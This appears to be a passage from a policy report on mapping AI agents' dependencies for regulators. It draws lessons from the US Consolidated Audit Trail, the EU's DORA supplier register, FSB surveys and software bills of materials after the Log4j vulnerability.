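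A country can adopt a common code without disclosing confidential data. Its regulators benefit immediately because they can combine their domestic databases, and the benefit grows as other countries adopt the code. A shared database is harder to agree on because each country has to change its secrecy laws and accept the risk of leaks, while much of the benefit goes to authorities elsewhere. The database is also less useful if an important market stays out. Common codes were necessary for a global view, but they did little to make countries willing to pool their data.

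### An AI agent in three countries

An investigation of an AI agent could run into all of these problems. Suppose a retailer in Ireland buys its customer assistant from a supplier, S. The assistant runs on model M, whose provider is in the United States, and takes payments through a service in Singapore. If each country made its own firms report, the authorities might receive the following:

| Country | Report |
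|---|---|
| Ireland | The retailer uses S |
| United States | S uses M |
| Singapore | The retailer uses the payment service |

Each authority knows one link. If the reports identify firms by LEI, a computer can match the Irish and American records through S's LEI and show that the retailer may depend on M.

Matching records by LEI can also create a false connection. If S sells a second assistant built on model N, the provider of N will report S as a customer too. The retailer would then appear in the combined records to depend on both models. The LEI identifies S but not the product the retailer bought, so the authority would need a code for the agent as well. Likewise, if the retailer has one agent for refunds and another for prices, both share its LEI. After a mistaken refund, investigators could identify the company but would need its records to find the agent.

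Many of the organisations involved would not have an LEI, because few companies outside finance need one. Authorities could copy the EU's method by telling model providers not to sell access to a business customer until it supplied a code. That would reach deployers and suppliers quickly, although small firms would probably object to another annual fee. The codes would also lapse unless providers had to check renewals. The rule would not cover people who host free tools as a hobby, because they cannot get an LEI, yet thousands of agents might call one of those tools.

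Agents could build the shared code for each call the way the transaction code for derivatives is built, starting with the calling firm's LEI. No two firms would then create the same code, but because the LEI is public, every service that handled the call would learn which company had made it. A random code would not reveal the company, and if it were long enough, duplicates would be very unlikely.

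### Pooling records or only totals

As of October 2026, international bodies do not appear to have agreed on a common format for records of AI dependencies or on who may see another country's records. Authorities that wanted to see dependencies beyond their own borders would have to decide how much to share.

A central database would be the easiest to search because it would hold the Irish, American and Singaporean records together. An investigator could start at M and follow the links to every deployer. But each country would have to send its firms' customer lists abroad before anything had gone wrong. An attacker who broke into the database would have the whole dependency map, and the country that hosted it might be able to demand the data through its own courts.

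Linked national databases would keep each country's records in that country until somebody needed them. After an outage of M, an index would show that the American database had records about M and S and that the Irish database also had records about S. The system would fetch both sets of records and join them. This is easier to defend politically, but it works only if every database along the chain responds. If the American authority refused, the Irish authority could not connect the retailer to M, even though the retailer is in Ireland. Countries that are home to the main model providers would therefore have much power over what others could see.

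The most modest option is to exchange totals. Each authority would count the agents that its own deployers run on each model and send only those counts to the others. In the earlier example of ten agents, seven used M and three used N, which gave a concentration index of 0.58. If the ten deployers were in three countries, the totals might look like this:

| Country of deployer | Agents on M | Agents on N |
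|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 |
| Singapore | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

The authorities can calculate the correct 0.58 without exchanging deployers' names. They need to share the counts, because they cannot calculate the combined index from the national indices alone. For example, two countries that each use only one model both have an index of 1. Their combined index is 1 if they use the same model, but 0.5 if they use different models and have equal numbers of agents.

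Totals go wrong if two countries count the same agent. Suppose the American authority also counts the seven agents that the provider of M reports as users of its model. The combined figures become 14 for M and three for N:

(14 ÷ 17)² + (3 ÷ 17)² = 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71

Nobody could remove the duplicates afterwards, because the totals contain no codes to compare. The authorities would have to agree in advance to count each agent only in the deployer's country.

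Totals also do not show which dependencies occur together. Suppose five of the ten agents use the payment service in Singapore. Only three agents do not use M, so at least two of these five use it, and all five might. If M and the payment service failed on the same day, between seven and ten agents would stop. To narrow that range, the authorities would need the individual records or a cryptographic method that counts the overlap without revealing the names.

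Counting agents by model would still be a sensible place to start. It would reveal a heavily shared model before it failed, and it would require much less legal change than the central systems the FSB considered. Tracing an incident requires records from each country involved. Twenty countries would need 190 agreements to arrange this in pairs, while a single agreement with common terms could cover all of them. It could be limited to serious incidents, so that an authority would have to open its records only when a failure had crossed its border.

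## The Consolidated Audit Trail: recording every event or only totals

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a US database that records individual stock market events, not only totals. It follows each order for US shares and options from the customer's instruction to the final trade or cancellation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ordered the system after the "flash crash" of May 2010. Share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

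Investigators of such an event had plenty of data, but it was spread across many separate systems. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes them. Regulators could request trading data from brokers through "blue sheets", but the replies covered only completed trades, not the orders behind them. One audit trail covered shares and another covered options, and some sources had no common identifier that a computer could use to join their records. Combining all the records into one sequence was slow and prone to error. The SEC proposed a single trail on 26 May 2010, the same month as the crash, and adopted the rule in 2012.

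### One order, two brokers and an exchange

Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. A has no connection to the exchange, so it passes the order to broker B, which sends it on. The exchange finds sellers for 600 shares and cancels the rest. The CAT would receive something like the following reports, though real ones have many more fields and the codes here are invented:

| Reporting firm | Event | Firm's own code | Code passed on |
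|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Takes the customer's order | A-17 | |
| Broker A | Sends it to B | A-17 | R-5 |
| Broker B | Receives it from A | B-88 | R-5 |
| Broker B | Sends it to the exchange | B-88 | R-9 |
| Exchange | Receives it from B | X-301 | R-9 |
| Exchange | Trades 600 shares | X-301 | |
| Exchange | Cancels 400 shares | X-301 | |

A computer joins A's two reports through the code A-17. It then uses R-5 to match A's report of sending the order with B's report of receiving it, much as a derivatives repository pairs two reports of one deal. It follows B-88 to R-9 and R-9 to X-301, and gives all seven reports the same order number. The SEC's rules call this a "daisy chain". This linking works even if A never learns which exchange B chose.

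The database also needs to show when two orders came from the same person. Each broker converts the customer's tax number into an interim value, and a separate system converts that value into a customer code. The code is the same at every broker, so regulators can follow one person's trading across the market without storing the tax number. The code is less reliable for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and get several codes.

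Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, and the CAT's operator tells them about errors by noon. Regulators can see raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms have until the third day to send corrections, and the corrected, linked records are ready on the sixth. The data therefore arrives too late to help anyone stop a crash, though it can help explain one afterward.

The chain can also break inside a firm. Brokers sometimes place one order in the market on behalf of customers whose orders they hold in another system. If the two systems have no direct link, the broker cannot easily report to the CAT which customer's order led to which market order. In the table, B would know that it had received R-5 and sent R-9, but not that they belonged together. The SEC has excused firms from reporting such links until January 2028 while it looks for a solution. It has also excluded spoken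 orders and quotes on exchange floors until July 2030.

### Fourteen years and 154 trillion events

The SEC approved a detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not declare the system complete until July 2024, 14 years after the original proposal. The SEC acknowledges that it did not expect the work to take eight years after it approved the plan.

The plan's estimate of data volume was also too low. The estimate was about 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. Automated quoting seems to account for much of the growth. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of quotes on the national options feed rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

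In 2016, the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost $55.8 million a year to operate, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The SEC then let the operator use cheaper storage, take longer to link records and delete most data after three years. The exchanges' budget for 2026 is about $156 million. At the 2024 volume, that is roughly one dollar per million events, not including what brokers and exchanges spend on preparing and correcting their own reports.

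The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) put the error rate at only 0.18% for shares and 0.20% for options in June 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable with the EU figures for unpaired derivatives, which measured whether two reports could be joined. Still, firms in the US system learn of many mistakes within hours and receive monthly report cards that compare them with similar firms, which probably helps keep errors low.

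### The dispute over who pays

The stock exchanges own the CAT jointly with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees brokers. Each owner has one vote on how to run it. Brokers pay part of the cost but can only advise. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and other securities firms, blames this structure for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". The growth in trading explains part of the overrun, but the owners also had less reason to save because they could pass their costs to brokers.

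In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the funding model the SEC had approved two years earlier. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, it did so mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers. The owners kept the database running with reserves collected under the old model. In March 2026 the SEC approved an interim model that divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The model bars the owners from charging members a new fee that directly passes on their share, and it requires billing of brokers to end in March 2028. Market participants challenged this model in court as well.

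In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that firms would report substantially the same information as now, but to the SEC or its contractor. Brokers would probably still bear much of the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which usually pass them on. The proposal would also replace numerical limits on reporting errors with a requirement that firms have written procedures for correcting them. That would give firms more flexibility but might make it harder to judge when a firm's data is too poor. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

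### Surveillance and the case for full records

The CAT originally had to collect names, addresses and tax numbers. The SEC dropped the requirement to report tax numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and in February 2025 it did the same for US individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) justified this on the grounds that criminals who broke into the database could use these details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. In January 2026 the SEC made the 2025 exemption permanent and extended it to foreign individuals and companies.

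Removing names reduces the harm a data breach could cause, but it doesn't answer the broader objection to surveillance. Lofchie, in *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*, quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce on people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". The CAT still records the trading of people nobody suspects, and regulators can follow a customer code from broker to broker and then ask one of them for the name.

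The best argument for the system is that some misconduct leaves little evidence in completed trades. Suppose a trader wants to buy 500 shares cheaply. He places orders to sell 10,000 shares, which he intends to cancel, so that other traders expect the price to fall. When the price falls, he buys his 500 shares and cancels the sell orders. A blue sheet would show an ordinary purchase of 500 shares. To detect this practice, called spoofing, an investigator needs the cancelled orders. If the trader placed them through a second broker, the investigator also needs a customer code to link them to him. The SEC says the CAT is the only source that gives regulators this order-level information across markets.

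The SEC has also cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, CNA reports. Front-running means trading ahead of a client's large order to profit from the price change it will cause. The case shows that investigators use the CAT for more than reconstructing crashes, although one case does not prove that they would have failed without it. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC there was "no realistic fallback". Their view deserves some weight because they help pay for the system, although some of them want the SEC to take over the cost.

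### What totals leave out

US regulators also receive daily totals. Clearing data shows how many trades each clearing firm handled and how many shares changed hands. The SEC describes such reports as typically a starting point that helps investigators decide which firms to contact. Investigators can learn little from them about a crash that begins and partly reverses within one afternoon.

For AI agents, recording totals would take far less data than recording every event. The ten thousand agents in the earlier example, at 5,000 calls a day each, would make 1.5 billion calls in 30 days. If each agent uses 20 services, a monthly count of each agent's calls to each service would take 200,000 lines, or one line for every 7,500 calls. These counts would be enough to find a model that most agents depend on.

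But totals don't record the order of events. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives a courier's agent a wrong address at 9:00, and the courier's agent calls a warehouse at 9:05. That second call could have passed on the wrong address. If it had happened at 8:55 instead, it could not have. The daily totals are the same in both cases, with one call from retailer to courier and one from courier to warehouse.

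Totals also don't show which path each request took. Suppose two retailers each send the courier's agent 50 requests, and it passes 50 to warehouse P and 50 to warehouse Q. If P fails, the totals don't show how many of the first retailer's orders are affected, which could be anywhere from none to 50.

Event records solve these problems only if the firms' clocks agree. If the courier's clock is ten minutes slow, its 9:05 call will appear in the records as 8:55, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the address never reached the warehouse. The CAT's rules therefore require firms to synchronise their clocks. A more robust solution for agents would be for each new call to include the code of the request that prompted it. The investigator could then reconstruct the order of the calls without relying on the clocks.

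The CAT's costs suggest that computing power need not be the main obstacle to collecting agent events. At the CAT's rate of a dollar per million events, processing 100 million two-sided reports a day from the ten thousand agents would cost about $100 a day. The real figure would be much higher, because a small system still needs staff and security, and one agent call can include pages of text. But even $1,000 a day would be far less than firms would spend on changing their software, though a low cost would not settle objections to surveillance.

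### Why long chains break

An event record is most useful when an investigator can follow a whole chain, and small error rates add up along the way. If a chain has ten links, and firms record each link correctly 99% of the time, the share of complete chains is:

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

About one chain in ten therefore has a gap. The longer the chain, the worse the problem becomes:

| Links in the chain | Complete chains if 99% of links are correct | Complete chains if 99.9% are correct |
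|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

If errors were independent, the CAT's error rate of about 0.2% per report would leave roughly 98.6% of orders with seven reports free of errors. For an agent that makes 50 calls during one task, the error rate per call record would have to be lower for the same share of tasks to be recorded without errors.

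Requiring two reports for each link makes complete chains rarer at first. If both sides must record a link for it to count as complete, and each does so 99% of the time, only 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of ten-link chains are complete. But the unmatched reports show where most of the gaps are, so firms can repair them. If they repaired four-fifths of the broken links, 96% of the chains would be complete. This is a good reason for the CAT to spend several days on corrections.

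The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they tend to fall in the same chains, fewer chains will have gaps. With 1% of links missing, anywhere from 90% to 99% of ten-link chains can be complete. Even 99% could be misleading, because if all the missing links came from supplier X's software, the authority would have good records of almost everything except incidents involving X.

Gaps also bias estimates of how far errors spread. Suppose half of all chains have two links and half have 50. At 99% accuracy per link, 98% of the short chains are complete but only 61% of the long ones are, so long chains make up 38% of the complete records instead of half. An authority that studied only complete chains would underestimate how often errors spread far.

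A broken chain can still be useful in a single investigation. If one of ten links is missing, the other nine show which firms were on either side of the gap, and the investigator can ask those firms what happened. Nobody will have time to do that when compiling statistics about thousands of incidents.

### Totals by default, events on demand

An authority could collect monthly totals and require firms to keep the event records. After a serious incident, it would ask for the records of the agents involved. The blue-sheet system works this way for completed trades. The CAT has also become a mixed system since customers' names were removed from it, with orders in a central database and identities at the brokers.

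This would avoid a permanent central record of everything agents do, but it would still cost money. The CAT's owners asked for comments on abolishing customer codes to save money. The industry complains about the CAT's budget, but according to the SEC, its representatives worried that without the codes regulators would send more blue-sheet requests, which would raise firms' costs.

Requests can also be slow. If an error passed through ten firms, an investigator might have to ask each one where it came from before contacting the next. At five working days per reply, that would take 50 working days. It would be faster if the first agent created a random code for the whole task and every later agent or service stored that code with its own record. The authority could then send the code to all relevant firms at once and have most of the replies within a week.

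The firms that hold the records may have caused the failure, and could lose or alter the evidence. Keeping records on both sides of each call offers some protection, since a supplier cannot delete the retailer's copy. Firms would also need a common format and a fixed period for keeping records. For trading reports, the SEC's new proposal would require records to be kept for three years, with the first two in an easily accessible place.

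A harder problem is that an authority can request records only when it has a reason to look. If something like the AI Village's search for a nonexistent contact list happened across several companies, each might not realise that the others had the same false information. Monthly totals would help only if the error caused an unusual number of calls. With central event records, an authority could search for such patterns before anyone complained, as US regulators can search for spoofing.

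A compromise would be to report only the events most likely to matter. The SEC has already excused brokers from reporting certain price quotes that cannot lead directly to a trade, because it decided that reporting them was not worth the cost. For agents, the authority might require reports only of calls that move money or change stored information. If those were 2% of the 50 million daily calls, it would receive reports on one million a day. In the AI Village case, such a rule would have captured the creation of the empty file but missed the other agents reading it, which is how the mistake spread.

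For most agents, it seems better to start by having firms report totals and supply event records on demand. Central event reporting is easier to justify where agents can move large sums or where a failure could spread within minutes. In either case, the authority should test the records before it needs them. It could ask firms to reconstruct 200 randomly chosen past tasks, each with ten links. If they could reconstruct only 180, the average link would be about 99% reliable, and the 20 failures would show which firms had to fix their records.

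## The EU register of technology suppliers to financial firms

An outage at a technology supplier can stop a bank from serving its customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025 (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*), addresses this risk. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The register is closer to a dependency map than a trade repository is, because it lists what firms need to operate.

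### One entry in a bank's register

For each contract, a firm records who supplies the service and which of the firm's functions it supports, such as making payments or handling claims. The firm also decides whether the function is critical or important, which roughly means that an interruption would seriously damage its finances, services or legal compliance. If so, the firm must assess how hard the supplier would be to replace and list the subcontractors on which the service depends.

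Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from a software firm. The agent answers questions and blocks lost cards. It runs on another company's model, and the software firm hosts it in a third company's cloud. The model provider happens to rent computers from the same cloud company. If the bank considers the function critical, the main parts of its entry would look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the bank records |
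|---|---|
| Contract | No. 114, customer-service agent |
| Direct supplier | The software firm |
| Function | Customer support, including blocking lost cards |
| Critical or important? | Yes |
| Replacing the supplier | Difficult |
| The software firm's subcontractors | The model provider and the cloud company |
| The model provider's subcontractor | The cloud company |

The bank reports the whole supply chain, not only its direct supplier. Because the entry lists only the model provider behind the agent the bank bought, it avoids the false connections that can appear when an authority joins separate reports by company code. The entry also shows that moving the agent to another cloud would not fully protect the bank from an outage at the first, because the model would still run there.

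The bank has to get most of these names from the software firm because it has no contract with the other two companies. If twenty banks buy the same agent, they should all report the same chain, and an authority can investigate if their reports name different model providers. This comparison will not catch the software firm's mistakes, because all twenty banks will have copied them.

### Where the model provider disappears

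If the bank decided that customer support was not critical, its entry would name the software firm but would not have to list any subcontractors, so the model provider would no longer appear in the register.

This could happen often. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed British financial firms about AI in 2024. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the firms gave a rating of highly material to only about 16% of the AI uses that third parties had implemented. For uses built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents, the figure was 12%.

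If 100 EU banks bought AI systems that ran on one provider's model, and judged those systems about as strictly as the UK firms did, the combined registers might connect only about 16 of the banks to that provider. The comparison is rough because "highly material" is not the same test as "critical or important", and the UK is outside DORA.

If no bank would suffer much from losing its agent, a list of every subcontractor behind it is mostly paperwork, so there is a reasonable case for leaving those 84 out. But each bank considers only its own losses. One bank whose agent stops can send its customers to a call centre. If 84 banks do so on the same morning, and several use the same call-centre company, many customers may not get through.

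A less burdensome rule would require firms to name the model provider for every AI service, critical or not. Suppose a bank has 450 non-critical contracts, each with four subcontractors, and 40 of the contracts involve AI. The bank would add 40 names under this rule, compared with 1,800 if it had to list every subcontractor.

The register has no field for the model or its version, so even a full entry identifies the companies but not the model. If the software firm moves the agent to a newer model from the same provider, the agent may behave differently, but the bank's entry stays the same.

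The software firm could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it in its own rented cloud space. The developer would then probably not appear in the register, because it would not be supplying a service to anyone in the chain. The FSB warns that pre-trained models often involve no formal contract but still create third-party risk. The risk of an outage is smaller, because the software firm's copy would keep working if the developer went out of business. But a serious flaw in the model would be in every firm's copy, and an authority could not use the register to find those firms.

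### The 2024 trial and the compulsory rounds

The EU authorities held a trial run in 2024. Only 6.5% of the participating firms passed all 116 data quality checks, according to Identigate's *DORA Register 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

The result is less alarming than it looks, because a single failed check was enough to keep a firm out of the 6.5%. If every firm had the same chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, that chance would be about 97.7%:

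0.977¹¹⁶ ≈ 0.067

The average firm would then have failed fewer than three of the 116 checks. But the failures were probably not independent. A firm that lacked valid supplier codes might have failed several checks for that one reason, and some registers were probably much worse than others.

If a bank enters the wrong code for the cloud company, authorities searching the combined registers for that company's customers will miss the bank. A register could also pass every automatic check but lack an important link, such as a model provider that the software firm forgot to mention.

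Firms had to submit their registers for the first time in spring 2025. The 2026 deadline was 31 March, but Identigate reports that national authorities set earlier dates, such as 20 March for the Dutch central bank and 22 March for the Dutch markets regulator. The EU authorities do not appear to have published pass rates for either compulsory round, so it is hard to know how much the data has improved since the trial.

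DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents. ESMA included those reports in its data quality review for the first time in 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA 2025 report on the quality and use of data* (2026). If one bank reported that an outage at the cloud company had stopped its agent, an authority could search the registers for other banks that might be affected.

### Nineteen critical suppliers

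In November 2025, the EU's three supervisory authorities for finance used the registers to choose which technology suppliers they would oversee directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they collected the registers and worked with national authorities to assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, including whether it supported critical or important functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers assessed as critical could object before the final decision.

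The authorities designated 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as large cloud companies, data centre operators, infrastructure and network providers, and suppliers of technology made for finance. National Technology News names the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services among them.

The designation drew on contract data, so that data has led to the supervisory authorities examining how the 19 companies manage risk. Financial regulators usually reach technology companies only through those companies' customers. The authorities published the suppliers' names without naming the banks that use them.

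Companies that mainly develop AI models are not among the groups Morgan Lewis describes, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell models as well as cloud services. A specialist model developer could be important to hundreds of banks without having a contract with any of them. The registers would then list it only as a subcontractor, and only where a bank had called the function critical. If few banks' registers listed the developer, that could be because few banks depend on it or because most of those that do have not called the function critical.

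### What a survey can find

The Bank of England and the FCA asked directly about AI suppliers in their 2022 and 2024 surveys, which the FSB considers among the richest public sources on the subject. The share of AI uses that third parties had implemented rose from 17% in the 2022 survey to 33% in the 2024 survey.

The surveys also asked firms to name their top three providers of models, cloud services and data. In 2024 the three leading model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The three leading cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

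The EU register would be a poor source for the 44% figure, because it has no separate field for models and does not require firms to name the subcontractors behind non-critical services. The survey could cover both models and these subcontractors. But an authority cannot use a survey that reports only shares to identify which banks to call after an outage.

The 44% figure also has limits, because it counts mentions rather than how heavily firms use each model. A firm that buys a finished agent may name the seller rather than the model's provider, especially if it doesn't know whose model the agent uses. The surveys were also two years apart, and the leading providers' share more than doubled before it was measured again.

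### The gaps the FSB found

Other countries have similar difficulties. In early 2025, the FSB surveyed its members about how they monitor AI in finance and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked financial firms about AI from outside suppliers. Only a few tried to identify which of those services were critical, and these tended to rely on the firms' own judgements. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

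The data is also collected infrequently and is hard to compare. Fewer than half of the authorities collected it every year, and none did so more often. Some financial firms classified an outside model they had modified as "third-party", while others called it "internally developed". A bank could therefore report less dependence after modifying a purchased model, even though it still relied on the same provider. Authorities generally did not survey the AI suppliers, who would know more about what their products run on.

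The FSB considers the suppliers behind a firm's direct suppliers among the hardest to assess. It divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, computing infrastructure, training data, models and applications. Few financial firms buy AI chips directly, but many depend on chip makers through their cloud companies. Some technology groups also sell both models and the computers that run them. The FSB therefore suggests counting how many AI services depend on a single supplier or on closely connected ones. In the bank example, if the cloud company bought the model provider, the two names in the register would belong to one group.

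The FSB also proposes measuring the share of AI applications that run on pre-trained models, and the cost and time of switching suppliers. It suggests that authorities review financial firms' registers of AI suppliers. EU authorities already have registers under DORA, but these cover technology in general, so AI can be hard to find in them. If the bank describes contract 114 only as "customer support software", people searching for agents will miss it.

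Several authorities told the FSB they preferred rules that treat all technologies alike. That makes sense for most of the register, since a cloud outage can stop an agent and a payment system equally. But this preference is a weaker reason to leave out questions about whether a service uses AI and, if so, whose model it runs on. Authorities in the FSB's survey themselves recommended replacing long questionnaires with a few high-value questions.

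The FSB's work in 2026 has concentrated on what financial firms should do. In June, it consulted on sound practices for their boards and senior managers (FSB, 2026). According to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, one of these was to manage the supply chain and concentration risks of outside AI suppliers, and the FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard.

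The final version appeared on 15 October 2026 with stronger recommendations on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. A bank that follows the guidance should understand its own suppliers better, but its supervisor would still have to collect that information from every bank to find the suppliers that banks share.

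According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB also recognised that an agent's abilities can change when it gets access to new tools. Annual registers are poorly suited to recording such changes.

### Copying the register outside finance

A similar register for other sectors would be small. If 20,000 firms each filed 500 lines a year, it would receive 10 million lines annually, less than a fifth of what the EU's derivatives repositories receive on an average day. Most of the cost would come from working out what to write on each line, but firms already have their contracts and would not need to record every call an agent makes.

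The legal duty matters because suppliers often have no other reason to disclose their subcontractors. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until the software firm discloses whose model the agent uses, but this works less well for a small bank dealing with a very large supplier. Outside finance, many deployers have no supervisor that could impose such a duty.

Yearly reporting would be a bigger weakness for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent's owner could connect it to a new tool in an afternoon. DORA requires firms to keep their own registers up to date, and authorities can ask to see them between yearly submissions. But if an authority doesn't ask, it won't find out about a change made the day after a submission until almost a year later. If changes occur evenly through the year, the average delay is about six months.

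More frequent filing would help only with dependencies that involve a contract. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a financial firm that gives a task to an agent, which then relies on a model, a data provider, a payment wallet or another agent. In one example, an agent buys market data from a second agent, asks a third to analyse a transaction and stores the record with a fourth. If the first agent chose the others during the task, the firm could not have listed them beforehand.

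Some of these purchases might not belong in the register even afterwards, because DORA defines technology services as ones that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. A single purchase of data for a few cents, or a free search tool that the agent finds online and uses once, would probably not qualify. An authority would therefore need records of actual calls to find such dependencies.

The register could also be made less repetitive. If the software firm sells its agent to 400 customers, a DORA-style rule could require each of them to describe the same chain, and to correct that description when the firm changes its model provider. The software firm could instead file the chain once and give the product a code, which each customer would enter in its own register. One correction would then update the information for all 400. Customers would still have to report what they use the agent for,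 since the software firm may not know whether a customer's agent blocks lost cards or only gives out branch opening hours.

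## Software bills of materials before and after Log4j

The EU register lists the companies behind a service but not the software inside it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) partly fills that gap. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components that also records which components depend on which. Sellers rarely write every component themselves and often use open-source libraries, which are packages of code that anyone can download and reuse, usually for free.

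### A program with five components

Suppose a dental practice buys a program for booking appointments. Its SBOM might include these details, which are invented apart from the name and maker of Log4j:

| Component | Producer | Version | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking program | The seller | 4.2 | |
| Web framework | Firm A | 3.0 | Booking program |
| Report builder | Firm B | 1.7 | Booking program |
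| Font library | A volunteer project | 2.5 | Report builder |
| Log4j | Apache Software Foundation | 2.14.0 | Report builder |

Log4j is a free library that records what a program does. The seller chose the report builder and may not know that Log4j came with it. Log4j is a transitive dependency of the booking program, meaning a dependency of a dependency.

If someone discovers a flaw in versions of Log4j before 2.15.0, the practice can search its SBOMs for the name and version. The search finds the last row, and the "Needed by" column leads back through the report builder to the booking program. The practice now knows which program to protect and that the seller may have to wait for Firm B to update the report builder.

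An SBOM that lists only the booking program's direct dependencies would include the report builder but not Log4j. To find Log4j, the practice would need a second SBOM from a firm it has never dealt with.

Even a complete SBOM shows only that Log4j is present. The booking program may be safe if it never uses the faulty feature. Sellers can report whether a program is affected in a separate security advisory, which a computer can match against the SBOM.

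### The search for Log4j in December 2021

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the volunteers who maintained the Log4j library accepted a faulty feature in 2013. The feature let Log4j look up data at an address contained in the text it was recording. An attacker could exploit this by getting a program to record a specially written line of text, for example by typing it into a search box. Log4j would then fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it.

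An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Details began to circulate on social media on 9 December, and the Apache Software Foundation released a corrected version of Log4j the next day. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare observed 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

Many organisations could not upgrade Log4j because they did not know which of their systems contained it. Apache had no list of users, since anyone could download the library, and nobody had a full list of the products that included it. Almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. In commercial products it was often buried under several layers of dependencies, where common scanning tools had trouble finding it.

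Organisations therefore scanned their systems and waited for their suppliers to tell them which products were affected. On 13 December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks, opened a public list of vulnerable products, and researchers and suppliers added to it. They were in effect compiling by hand, during the emergency, an index that complete SBOMs could have provided in advance. Where no upgrade was available, engineers deleted the faulty file, blocked suspicious traffic or disconnected machines from the network.

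Researchers soon discovered more flaws in Log4j, and organisations had to upgrade from version 2.15.0 to 2.16.0, then 2.17.0 and finally 2.17.1, all for flaws disclosed in December. An organisation that had recorded only that its systems contained Log4j would have had to inspect each copy again to find its version. With version numbers on record, it could have picked out the copies that still needed upgrading.

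### What the search cost

One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 16 years of one person's work. The figure includes repairs and other work as well as the search for Log4j, so it does not measure how much time SBOMs would have saved.

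The Board found that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j. They also had more technical resources and well-practised procedures, so their inventories were not the only reason they did well. But even a large and skilled team needs to know where a copy of Log4j is before it can repair it.

None of the SBOM users who spoke to the Board had used the lists to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation for reading the lists. The result was poor, but the US government had published its first minimum standard for SBOMs only five months before the emergency. The Board also had just 90 days for its review and acknowledged that it had not reached some sectors, including medical devices.

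The Board nevertheless recommended that developers supply SBOMs with their software and that the government use its buying power to encourage this. It also asked CISA to explore a central inventory of all software used by federal agencies, because none existed.

Log4j did less damage than many experts had predicted. The Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, though many organisations did not collect or report information about attacks. On that evidence, the best-documented consequence of not knowing where Log4j was is the work of looking for it.

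### US and EU requirements

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 called for work on SBOMs before anyone had reported the Log4j flaw. In response, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* that July. It asked for seven pieces of information: the supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, author of the list and time of its creation.

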